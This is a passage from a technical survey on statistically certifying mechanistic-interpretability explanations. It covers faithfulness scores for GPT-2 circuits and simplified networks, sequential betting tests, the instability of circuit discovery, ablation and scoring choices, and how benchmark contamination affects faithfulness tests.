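| Drop random units | 0.521 | 0.954 | 249 | 3,549 |

Heavy swaps change about 128 of the 256 units at a time, and mild ones about 26. No simplification came near 0.90 under heavy swaps, but several passed under mild ones, including the one that had scored 0.689. That explanation has no single faithfulness score, because the two kinds of swap test different things, and a larger sample would not reconcile the results. Heavy swaps create mixtures of two images that ordinary inputs may never produce, so failing on them matters mainly to someone who plans to edit the network.

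The intervention distribution also affected how much the choice of score mattered. With $p$ at 0.2 or below, faithfulness was between 0.94 and 0.99 whether Asiaee scored matching predictions or the distance between the two outputs. At 0.5, faithfulness was 0.674 when scored by matching predictions and 0.578 when scored from KL divergence, and the intervals did not overlap. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, from weak to strong.

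In this experiment, the result for a fourth method, which sets the dropped units to zero, looks like a bug. The method agreed with the original model about 10% of the time, which is chance for ten digits, even when it kept 384 of the 512 units. Keeping a random 384 gave 98.8% agreement. A confidence interval for such a score can be valid, but only for the code that someone ran, which may not do what they intended.

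### What the 13-head circuit was certified for

The second experiment used the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. The model runs on a corrupted prompt with different names, while the heads in the circuit get back the outputs they had on the original, clean prompt. Let $g$ be the model's preference for the right name over the other one. The score is the share of the lost preference that comes back, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

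$$\text{recovery} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(\frac{g_{\text{patched}}-g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}}-g_{\text{corrupted}}}\right)$$

| Circuit | Average recovery | Samples to show 0.90, betting | Same, Hoeffding | Samples to show 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | 110 | over 2,000 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | 118 | over 2,000 | 1,545 |
| 9 heads | 0.970 | 104 | 1,973 | 413 |
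| 11 heads | 0.971 | 104 | over 1,900 | 369 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 | 357 |

No circuit reached 0.95 within 2,000 samples using Hoeffding's inequality. With the betting method, the best circuits reached it within a few hundred runs of the model, which makes this kind of check practical.

The small circuits pass too easily for recovery to be good evidence of a complete explanation. Three heads reached 0.90 after 110 samples, only eight more than the full circuit needed, and the other ten heads raised average recovery by less than one percentage point. This is partly because restored clean values can carry information from the clean prompt along connections outside the circuit, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The three heads are "name movers", which copy the answer to the end of the sentence, so their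 clean outputs already include the effects of every earlier head that helped determine which name to copy. The test therefore shows that these heads carry the answer, but not which earlier parts of the model find it. Overwriting everything outside the circuit, as Shi and colleagues did, is a harder test.

Clipping hides a different failure, because a circuit whose preference for the right name is three times as strong as the model's gets a score of 1, the same as a perfect match. When Miller and colleagues ablated every connection outside the published Mary and John circuit, its median recovery was well over 100%. Under another form of ablation, recovery reached tens of thousands of percent on a few prompts. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48, where 1 would be a match, for a circuit that handles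 one type of temporarily ambiguous sentence.

Asiaee defends clipping by arguing that extreme values often come from interventions that push the network into states it never normally reaches. That is a fair reason to limit the influence of outliers, and betting also needs scores with known limits. But the score could be symmetrical around 1. If $r$ is the recovery before clipping, $1-\min(1,|r-1|)$ also stays between 0 and 1, and it gives recoveries of 1.3 and 0.7 the same score.

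The guarantee also covers only new prompts from the declared distribution, and clustering limits it as before. For a claim about new templates, the gambler has to bet on one average score per template, much as *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* recommends betting on averages of independent blocks. Miller and colleagues count 15 templates in the standard dataset for this task. Even if all 15 had perfect scores and the gambler staked everything on each, the capital against 0.90 would reach only 4.9, so no number of prompts from those templates could certify 0.90 for new ones.

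### How much of the saving is real?

Asiaee reports that betting reduces the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 30. Much of that reflects how wasteful the Hoeffding sequence is. It needs 889 samples to show 0.90 even for an exact copy of the original network, because by look 889 its error probability for a single look has shrunk to about one in 26 million. For a yes/no score, the counts for several methods can be worked out directly:

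| Method | Items to show 0.90, no disagreements | With one disagreement | Valid if checked after every item? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asiaee's Hoeffding sequence | 889 | 911 | Yes |
| Hoeffding bets, tuned for this case | 150 | 170 | Yes |
| Asiaee's betting rule | 64 | 93 (if at item 30) | Yes |
| Staking everything | 29 | Never | Yes |
| Exact test of fixed size | 29 | 46 | No |

The second row uses a Hoeffding-type capital process that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also describe, with a constant stake chosen in advance for a threshold of 0.90. Compared with that process, the betting rule reduces the data needed by a factor of a little over two, not fourteen.

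The last two rows agree because staking everything multiplies the capital by $1/0.9$ for each agreement. The capital therefore reaches 20 exactly when $0.9^n$ falls below 0.05, which is the zero-failure bound from the previous section. But the gambler loses everything after one disagreement. The cap of 0.5 slows the test but limits the loss from each disagreement, and it is rather cautious for explanations that rarely fail. A constant stake of 1 would need only 32 agreements and could still recover from a disagreement.

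The main results in the MNIST table fit this arithmetic. The best simplification passed after 64 samples, the fewest the rule allows, so it had no disagreements. Merged units took 93 samples, which is how many the rule would require with one disagreement.

If an evaluator is willing to fix the sample size in advance, the exact test is hard to beat on yes/no scores. Betting is more useful when scores are graded or when nobody knows how good the explanation is. In one experiment, betting needed 4,725 samples to show that the faithfulness of a version of the MNIST network, which was about 0.92, exceeded 0.90. In another, the median over five runs was 1,217. A fixed-size test with 80% power would need roughly 1,300 samples, but planning it would require already knowing that the faithfulness was about 0.92.

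#### Why a two-point margin takes thousands

The equivalence test with a two-point margin and a 12% flip rate needs 2,570 items, about 25 times the 102 samples for the 13-head circuit. Most of the difference comes from the threshold. The circuit's average recovery of 0.972 is 7.2 points above the 0.90 threshold, and the number of samples falls with the square of that distance. With a threshold of 0.95, the distance is 2.2 points and the number of samples rises to 357.

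The rest is mostly due to variance. A score between 0 and 1 that averages 0.972 has a variance of at most 0.027, compared with 0.12 for the net difference when 12% of items flip. A one-sided claim also needs fewer items than a two-sided one.

The smaller count only shows that an explanation agrees with the model on at least 90% of items, so their accuracy could still differ by up to ten points. To rule out a difference of two points or more this way, a researcher would have to show agreement above 98%, which takes 149 items without a disagreement.

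#### Does the guarantee hold under peeking?

Asiaee checked the coverage of the sequences in 500 runs per setting on the MNIST network. In the harshest setting, the evaluator looked after every ten samples and stopped at the first interval that excluded a chosen value. The lowest coverage of the betting sequences was 0.930 for the 90% intervals, 0.966 for the 95% intervals and 0.992 for the 99% intervals, so the guarantee held at every level. The paper's summary gives 0.930 as the lowest coverage, which would be a failure for 95% intervals, but the appendix shows that it belongs to the 90% intervals. The Hoeffding sequences contained the true value in every run of every setting, which is another sign that they are much wider than necessary.

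These guarantees are for one explanation chosen in advance. A researcher who tries several circuits and reports the best needs a further correction.

### Hunting for failures

Once a failure turns up, the natural next step is to look for more like it, then weight the results to recover the true failure rate. Let $\tilde q$ be the distribution that concentrates on suspected failures. Asiaee draws interventions from a mixture of $\tilde q$ and the declared distribution $\Pi$, and multiplies each score by a weight $w$:

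$$q = (1-\alpha)\,\Pi + \alpha\,\tilde q, \qquad w = \frac{\Pi(I)}{q(I)} \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

The researcher can change $\tilde q$ after every result, as long as she sets it before seeing the next score. Mixing in $\Pi$ keeps any single weight from becoming huge.

The same arithmetic works for prompts. Suppose one prompt in eight mentions a kiss, and a circuit fails on 20% of those and on no others, so its true failure rate is 2.5%. A researcher who suspects kisses draws 30% of her sample from kiss prompts alone and the rest from the usual mixture. Kiss prompts then make up 38.75% of the sample, and the unweighted failure rate is 7.75%. Weighting each kiss prompt by 0.125/0.3875, or about 0.32, brings the expected failure rate back to 2.5%. She sees about three times as many kiss prompts as the usual mixture would give her, and her estimate for the whole population is still unbiased.

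An unbiased sampling method is not necessarily faster. Asiaee compared random sampling with two kinds of targeting in two tasks, with five runs each. Fixed targeting favoured units with large outgoing weights, and updated targeting favoured units that had been part of earlier failures. The table gives the median number of samples.

| Task | Random sampling | Fixed targeting | Updated targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
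| Show that faithfulness is below 0.70 (it was about 0.55) | 88 | 201 | 118 |
| Show that faithfulness is above 0.90 (it was about 0.92) | 1,217 | 1,708 | 3,800 |

Asiaee concludes that targeting helps more with finding failures than with certifying good explanations. The experiment does not show that targeting saves samples. Random sampling needed the fewest samples at the median in both tasks, although updated targeting needed fewer in three of the five runs of the first task. The first task also gave targeting little chance to help, because the explanation failed on nearly half of all trials. Targeting should help more when failures are rare and have something in common, as with the kisses.

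The weights increase the number of samples needed for certification, because the method divides each weighted score by the largest possible weight to keep it between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.3$, an agreement then adds at most 3.5% to the capital against 0.90, instead of 5%. For the simplification that passed after 64 samples, the median count rose to 121 at $\alpha = 0.3$ and 255 at $\alpha = 0.7$.

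Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found something similar when estimating a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. They used earlier models' results to predict which questions would be most informative, but choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better. According to their analysis, this is because the predictions can be wrong, and because a rule that rarely picks some questions gives those questions such large weights that the gambler has to bet cautiously.

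Choosing interventions carefully can help much more when the aim is to decide between a few candidate explanations. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) starts with several causal models that fit everything observed so far. At each step, its method considers the interventions on which the remaining candidates disagree and runs the one that changes the fewest variables. Deciding between the candidates took changes to 8.6 variables on average, compared with 25.9 for random interventions and 7.0 for a method given the right answer from the start. One wrong prediction is enough to eliminate a candidate, but a single failure is little help in estimating how often an explanation fails.

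## How much depends on how the explanation was found and scored?

The calculations so far treat the explanation and the scoring rule as fixed, and estimate how far a result on sampled items might be from the result over the population. Testing more items reduces only that error. A circuit also depends on the prompts and settings used to find it, and its score depends on how the rest of the model was ablated and how the model's outputs were turned into a number.

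### Rerunning the search for a circuit

Many automated methods find a circuit by scoring each connection between components, averaging the scores over a set of prompts, and keeping the connections with the largest averages. To score a connection, they replace the value it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt and measure the change in the model's output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so exact scores take tens of thousands of runs per prompt. A popular shortcut, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates all the scores at once by multiplying the change in each connection's value by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that value. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the original and corrupted prompts.

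*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats the resulting circuit as a statistical estimate and measures how much it varies. In GPT-2 small, a connection's exact score often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, so a connection whose true score is within about 10% of the cutoff can easily be in the circuit for one sample and not the next.

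They drew 100 bootstrap resamples of the discovery data, reran the whole search on each and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. The *Jaccard index* measures overlap as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits of equal size have an overlap of 0.56, about 72% of each circuit's connections are also in the other. *Circuit error* is the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the model's. The table gives averages over GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter Llama models, on the Mary and John task, the greater-than task and subject-verb agreement.

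| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resample of the same data | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset from the same source | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

The low error for paraphrasing is misleading because that row leaves out subject-verb agreement, on which the Llama circuits had errors of 74% to 80%. On the five model-task combinations that appear in all three rows, the overlaps are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, and the errors are 38%, 16% and 15%.

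The bootstrap figures are also odd, because a bootstrap resample is supposed to imitate a new dataset. For the Mary and John task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the average error was 69% with bootstrap resamples but 22% with new datasets. The same search without resampling also gave a 69% error, so resampling does not seem to have caused the failures. The original data probably differed from the new datasets in some other way, perhaps in size.

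Changing the search settings could alter the circuits even more. For the greater-than task in the same Llama model, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. Their errors were 19% and 20%. For the Mary and John task, circuits of six and nine connections shared only one, an overlap of 0.071, but both had errors of 69%, so they would have failed a held-out test anyway.

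Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Of the eight combinations for which they list bootstrap results, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets that standard. The Mary and John circuits in GPT-2 small had an average overlap of 0.67.

They also distinguish instability from *non-identifiability*, where even unlimited data would not single out one circuit. A larger discovery set should reduce instability from sampling but cannot remove non-identifiability.

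### A steadier method and mixed templates

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to the way EAP-IG scores connections. Suppose the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ steps. Let $a_k$ be a connection's value at step $k$, and let $g_k$ be the gradient there. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in value by the average gradient, while their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change that happens during that step:

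$$\text{EAP-IG} = \frac{a_K-a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

The difference can change which connection ranks first. Suppose the output is $a^2 + 0.8b$, with $a = t^2$ and $b = t$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The first connection contributes 1 to the change in output and the second 0.8. With many small steps, CEAP gives these scores, but EAP-IG gives 0.67 and 0.8, so it ranks the less important connection first. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP's scores (in the limit of small steps) always rank contributions correctly, while EAP-IG's can rank them wrongly.

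The comparison of CEAP and EAP-IG covered four models and three tasks. For each task, each method found a circuit from each of four 1,000-prompt subsets drawn from about 10,000 prompts, and the six possible pairs of circuits were compared. CEAP's circuits generally overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, with similar faithfulness. A better scoring method can therefore remove some of the variation, though the exact scores would still differ between prompts.

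Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. A circuit averaged over a mixture of templates will therefore depend on the proportions in the mixture.

This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts. But they averaged scores over many prompts before choosing connections, and similar mixtures of templates can give similar averages even if individual prompts use different circuits. They also did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, which are Wu and colleagues' clearest example.

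Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express a task in endless ways. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since overlap measures which connections two circuits share, not whether they compute different things. However, in one example with practical consequences, they patched a circuit from one prompt into the model's run on another to encourage plural verbs, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

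### Do different circuits matter if they are equally faithful?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. Their models had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence of unrelated words. The researchers divided the words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control set that mixed the bands. In each of five models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they searched for a circuit three times per set, using fresh data each time, which gave 75 circuits.

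Two circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped by 0.795 on average in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest. Circuits from different bands overlapped by 0.013 to 0.032 less. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from rerunning the search, and very little from the change in word frequency.

Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits also helped on the other bands. When added to the connections that all the sets shared, they raised accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers in which two rules relied on different components, and the same tests detected the difference. But on the copying task, the tests had 80% power to detect a same-band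 advantage only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

A researcher can use held-out prompts to test whether a particular circuit reproduces the model's answers, even if another circuit does so equally well. But she can't use the same test to show that she has found the connections the model uses, because rival circuits would pass it too.

Requiring a circuit to be complete and minimal does not guarantee a unique answer. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that a circuit can meet the formal criteria for faithfulness, completeness and minimality while containing a smaller circuit that also meets all three.

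Circuits that share a mechanism may still perform differently. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer words. The researchers attribute the difference to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits kept more connections. A test set would need enough rare words to reveal the weakness of a common-word circuit.

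One remedy is to run the search several times and keep the connections that most runs select. Doing this with three runs raised accuracy by about five points. The combined circuit is a new explanation, so it needs its own held-out test.

### How an 87% score becomes 150%

In the original paper, the Mary and John circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues varied the details of the test, with the following effects on the score.

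| Detail | Original test | Alternative | Effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Whole attention heads | Single connections | Rises to about 150% |
| Replacement value | Average over prompts with three different names | Value from one such prompt | Falls |
| Where to ablate | Only at the positions the circuit specifies | At every position | Falls |
| Prompts for the average | About seven per template | More | Rises |
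| Formula | Ratio of averages | Average of ratios | Rises |

The order of the names also mattered. Prompts that start "When John and Mary went to the store, John ..." scored higher than prompts that start "When Mary and John went to the store, John ...", so the overall score depends on how many of each the test contains. The number of prompts used to compute the replacement average probably matters because an average over a few prompts is still biased towards particular wrong names, and these biases cancel out over more prompts.

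Ablating single connections is the better test here, because the discoverers described their circuit as a set of connections. Ablating only whole heads leaves many connections outside the circuit intact. This made the Mary and John circuit look closer to the model than it was, with a score of 87% instead of 150%, where 100% would match the model. A similarly lenient test raised the accuracy of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

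There is often no single right replacement value, because the choice partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny network compiled from a program that calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, so the circuit has to include the connection, whereas using its value from another input leaves the information intact, so the circuit can omit it. Earlier researchers had searched with replacement values from other inputs but judged the results against circuits defined by zeros, and three automated methods appeared to miss parts of the answer. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement value for both steps and had every method score connections directly, all three recovered the circuit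 perfectly.

The results from Méloux and colleagues include a similar case. Two settings produced the same six connections for the Mary and John task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, but the reported error was 69% for one and 82% for the other, presumably because the settings used different replacement values for the rest of the network.

#### Two ways to average a ratio

Let $m_i$ be the model's preference for the right name on prompt $i$, and let $c_i$ be the circuit's. The published score divides the circuit's average preference by the model's. The alternative calculates $c_i/m_i$ for each prompt and then averages. The two are related by

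$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i m_i} = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}\cdot\frac{c_i}{m_i}$$

The ratio of averages gives more weight to prompts where the model has a strong preference, while the average of ratios weights every prompt equally.

Suppose the model's preferences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The ratio of averages is 2.5/2.5, or 100%. The average of the ratios, 75% and 200%, is 137.5%. On a third prompt, the model is almost undecided, with a preference of 0.01, and the circuit's preference is 1.01. The circuit is off by one unit, as it was on the other two prompts, but the ratio is 10,100%. Including this prompt raises the ratio of averages to about 120% and the average of ratios to about 3,460%.

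Wu and colleagues show that real outliers mostly arise in this way. On one subject-verb prompt, the ratio was 0.27 away from its ideal value of 1 for a circuit of 31 connections, but about 80 away for a larger circuit. Across prompts, the most extreme ratios occurred where the model's response was close to zero, and the actual gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller there. They therefore consider the extreme scores largely harmless.

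These outliers still make the average of ratios hard to estimate. A few prompts on which the model has almost no preference can determine the result, and a sample that contains none of them gives an error bar that is far too narrow. If the model's preference can be arbitrarily close to zero, the average may not converge as the sample grows.

The ratio of averages avoids this problem but lets errors cancel, as in the example that scored 100% despite an error on both prompts. In Miller and colleagues' tests of the Mary and John circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the model much better on average than on individual prompts. Averaging $|c_i - m_i|$ avoids both problems, because it never divides by a small number and errors in opposite directions cannot cancel.

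### Calibration samples and answer filters

Some compression methods have a step similar to the discovery run. GPTQ and AWQ, two 4-bit quantization methods, use a small sample of text, called calibration data, to decide how to round a model's weights. Singh drew five calibration samples from the same corpus, each with 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, and ran both methods on each sample. The tests covered four models and two benchmarks, and in five of the eight model-benchmark combinations, which method was more accurate depended on the calibration sample.

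Three of the five reversals were on GSM8K, where the test had only 1,000 questions and the average gap between the methods was at most 1.25 standard errors, so a few close answers could have changed the ranking. The other two were on MMLU, which had 14,042 questions. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU, GPTQ's accuracy minus AWQ's was −1.6, −2.7, −4.7, +1.8 and −1.4 points for the five samples. The standard error from the choice of questions is only about 0.36 points, so anyone who had used only the fourth sample would have seemed to have strong evidence that GPTQ was better, although AWQ was more accurate on average across the five.

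Singh discusses an objection from earlier work, which found that newer models are fairly insensitive to calibration data. Both findings can be true, because even if a method's accuracy changes by only a point or two between samples, that is enough to reverse the ranking of two methods whose scores are that close.

The rule for extracting answers from a model's responses can affect measured accuracy much more than the calibration sample does. Singh scored the same 1,000 GSM8K responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model with two filters from the same testing software. Accuracy was 23.2% with the strict filter and 56.6% with the flexible one. The strict filter rejected 617 responses, 336 of which were correct according to another answer extractor. The model tended to write "$18" where the strict filter accepted only "18".

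The standard error for either accuracy is about 1.5 points, which does not reflect the 33-point difference between them. On a separate set of 200 questions, changing the filter altered the scores of 45.5%, while quantizing the model altered 28.7% on average.

Applying the same filter to an explanation and its original model does not fully solve the problem. If a replacement model gets the same sums right but drops the dollar signs, its accuracy will look much higher under the strict filter. Similarly, scoring on the Mary and John task can require the right name either to rank above the other name or to be the top prediction overall. A circuit whose top prediction is "them" can pass under the first rule but always fails under the second.

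### Combining item variance and run variance

A filter or an ablation method is a choice, so its effect is best shown by reporting the score under each reasonable alternative. Calibration samples and discovery data are random draws, and their effect can go into the standard error. Suppose a researcher runs a method $R$ times and tests every result on the same $n$ independent items. Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ be the standard deviation between runs and $\sigma_{\text{item}}$ the standard deviation between items. The variance of the average score is approximately

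$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{n}$$

More items reduce only the second term. For GPTQ and AWQ on the Llama model above, the difference in accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.38 points across calibration samples. The two methods' answers had a flip rate of 18%, so $\sigma_{\text{item}}$ is about 42 points. The next table gives the resulting standard errors, which are slightly too large because some item noise is counted twice.

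| Runs | Items | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.7 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.4 points |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2.4 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 10,000 | 1.1 points |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.7 points |

Five runs with 1,000 items each give a more precise answer than one run with 10,000, and they take half as many test answers. The same chance variation affects every item in a run, so the run acts as one large cluster. For a claim about the methods, 10,000 items from one run are worth about 310 independent items, and adding more items from that run could not raise this above about 320.

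The run variance drops out if the claim is about a single finished object, such as one compressed model or one published circuit. A test of whether a particular compressed model is as accurate as the original needs to account only for the item variance, and 10,000 items may be plenty. The run variance matters when the claim is about a method, for example that GPTQ beats AWQ or that a discovery method finds faithful circuits.

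AWQ led by an average of 1.7 points on the Llama model, but five runs are still few. The 95% interval extends about 3.1 points either side, using the Student's t multiplier of 2.78 for five runs, and so includes zero. Singh's bootstrap, which resampled both calibration samples and questions, makes the result look firmer, since it reversed the ranking only 4% of the time. But Singh warns that a bootstrap over five runs gives little information about the full range of possible runs, and that the experiment doesn't show that five are enough.

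When a circuit-finding method is run only once, variation between runs can add more uncertainty than the sampling of test prompts, even on a small test set. In Méloux and colleagues' bootstrap runs on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, circuit error averaged 11%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points between circuits. At that error rate, the standard deviation between prompts is about 31 points, so testing on about 130 prompts brings the standard error from prompt sampling down to 2.7 points as well. With more prompts than that, most of the uncertainty about the method comes from having run it once. The threshold may be somewhat higher than 130, because part of the variation between circuits could come from the prompts used to score them.

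The earlier formula for dividing a budget between new problems and repeated answers also applies here, with discovery runs as the problems and test prompts as the answers. If one discovery run takes as much compute as scoring 10,000 prompts, the best number of fresh prompts per run is $\sqrt{134 \times 10{,}000}$, or about 1,160. Discovery can take enough compute to make this a real constraint. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours for their extractions, which is nearly ten for each of the 75 circuits.

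## When is held-out data not really held out?

The calculations so far assume that the explanation is tested on new items. If the items are not new, a larger test set does not solve the problem. An item may have been in the original model's training data. The researcher may also have fitted the explanation to that item or to a near copy, or used earlier results on it to decide which explanation to report.

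### When the original model has seen the test items

*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in the data used to fit a model. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI tested for it by writing GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new school mathematics problems in the style of the GSM8K benchmark. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, which suggested that they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

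In later experiments, researchers contaminate models on purpose. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tunes a seven-billion-parameter model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of each of six benchmarks. The model then averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% when it was trained on 15,000 ordinary examples instead.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on text that included up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test set of 5,000 competition problems. Ten copies or fewer made little difference to the scores, while about 100 copies brought them close to the maximum. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell to almost zero, so the models had memorised solutions without learning the mathematics.

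In another experiment, training on the answers still improved accuracy when the tasks were reworded. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 programming tasks with four possible answers each. Each task contained a code, and only a private list linked that code to the right answer. Singh trained add-on modules on half of the links each, repeating every link 64 times. Accuracy was 3.2 to 10.7 points higher on tasks whose links were in a module's training data, and 3.2 to 10.3 points higher when Singh reworded those tasks.

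The two results probably differ because the models memorised different things. A reworded *LeakScale* task keeps the same link between code and answer, whereas a MATH solution is a long text that the model has to reproduce almost word for word. The *LeakScale* models were also at least 20 times larger. Because the researchers chose the amount of contamination, neither experiment provides an estimate of how much it inflates real scores.

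Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, looked for contamination in 47 public models by comparing accuracy on original and paraphrased items from four benchmarks. A model that has memorised the published wording should do worse on the paraphrase. But paraphrasing can also make items harder for every model (by about 21 points on one benchmark), so they subtracted the drop in a clean reference model. They checked the method on models that other researchers had contaminated deliberately:

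| Fine-tuning data | Extra accuracy on the original wording | Models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own training set (no contamination) | −1.2 points | 0 of 2 |
| Test set, one pass | +6.2 points | 5 of 8 |
| Test set, standard dose | +18.7 points | 6 of 8 |
| Paraphrased test set | −9.1 points | 0 of 8 |

The method missed a quarter of the models given the standard dose and all of those trained on paraphrases. Comparing paraphrases with newly written items did detect the paraphrased leak, with a gap of 33.4 points. The false-alarm check used only two clean models, so it gives little evidence of how often the method wrongly flags a model.

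Among the public models, the median extra accuracy was zero and the 95th percentile was 3.5 points, about the smallest effect the method can detect. The largest gain was 16.4 points, for a 110-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. A typical model therefore gained little from the exact published wording, but most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and test items may have had more chances to enter the training data of newer models. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues that even access-controlled benchmarks can reach training data through merged datasets, further pretraining or the outputs of other models.

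### What recall does to a faithfulness test

Contamination makes a benchmark score a poor measure of ability. In a faithfulness test, though, the original model's behaviour is the target, including anything it recalls. Suppose the model recalls a share $r$ of the test items. Let $a$ be the explanation's rate of agreement with the model on the other items and $c$ its rate on the recalled ones. The measured agreement is

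$$(1-r)\,a + r\,c$$

When a model recalls answers to some test items, measured agreement falls if the explanation does not reproduce that recall. If the model recalls 20% of the items, and the explanation agrees with it on half of those and 95% of the rest, the measured agreement is 86%. The explanation might therefore fail the test even if it is a good account of how the model solves unfamiliar problems.

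If the explanation preserves the model's recall of memorised answers, the measured agreement can be too high. Suppose the model recalls the answers to half the items, and the explanation matches it on all of those but only 80% of the rest. The explanation then scores 90%. This could happen with a replacement model that keeps most of the original network, or with a circuit that includes the layers where the memorised answers are stored. Matches on recalled items are not evidence for a claim about how the model works out an answer.

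A researcher can separate these effects by testing both models on published items and on newly written ones. Suppose the original model's accuracy is 90% on published items and 80% on new ones, while the explanation's is 82% and 80%. The gap appears only on published items, which suggests that the explanation lacks the model's recall of them. This is a failure if the explanation is meant to predict the model's output on published items, but not if it is only meant to show how the model solves new ones.

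GPT-2 small dates from 2019, before researchers published the Mary and John circuit, so it cannot have memorised their prompts. But a model trained recently may well have seen the standard example sentence many times. New names and places make exact recall unlikely, but new sentence structures are safer.

### Transcoders and memorised text

Memorised text seems to be a particular problem for replacement models. Georg Lange, who worked on cross-layer transcoders, reports that they fail on memorised sequences, although these should be the simplest to reproduce. He said this in an online discussion, gave no failure rate and said the researchers could not yet explain the failures. If the problem is general, a replacement model's score will depend on how much memorised text the test set contains.

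The opposite can also happen, where a transcoder memorises something that the original model did not. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example in which the original model returns the absolute value of each of its inputs. It can do this with two simple units per input, one for positive values and one for negative:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

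ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The transcoder learned these same units when trained on varied data. Olah then changed the training data so that about 5% of it was copies of one point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this point and produced the whole answer at once.

Such a feature might add $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ to each of the first three outputs. This equals 1 on the repeated point, so all three outputs are right. But if the third input falls to 0.5, the feature adds 0.5 to each output, whereas in the original model only the third output should change. Changing one input at a time can therefore reveal an error that testing the repeated point cannot.

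In Olah's experiments, these features appeared only when the training data repeated a point and training penalised having many active features. Training the transcoder to match how the original's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs largely removed the problem. Olah presents these results as very preliminary, and the example is far simpler than a language model. It still implies that a transcoder's training text is part of its discovery data, so that text should not contain test prompts either.

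A transcoder can also misrepresent the mechanism when no text is repeated. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the transcoder replaces several steps of a small logic network with one-step shortcuts that give the same outputs. This resembles the collapsed chain in Ameisen and colleagues' Copenhagen example.

### Overlap between discovery and test prompts

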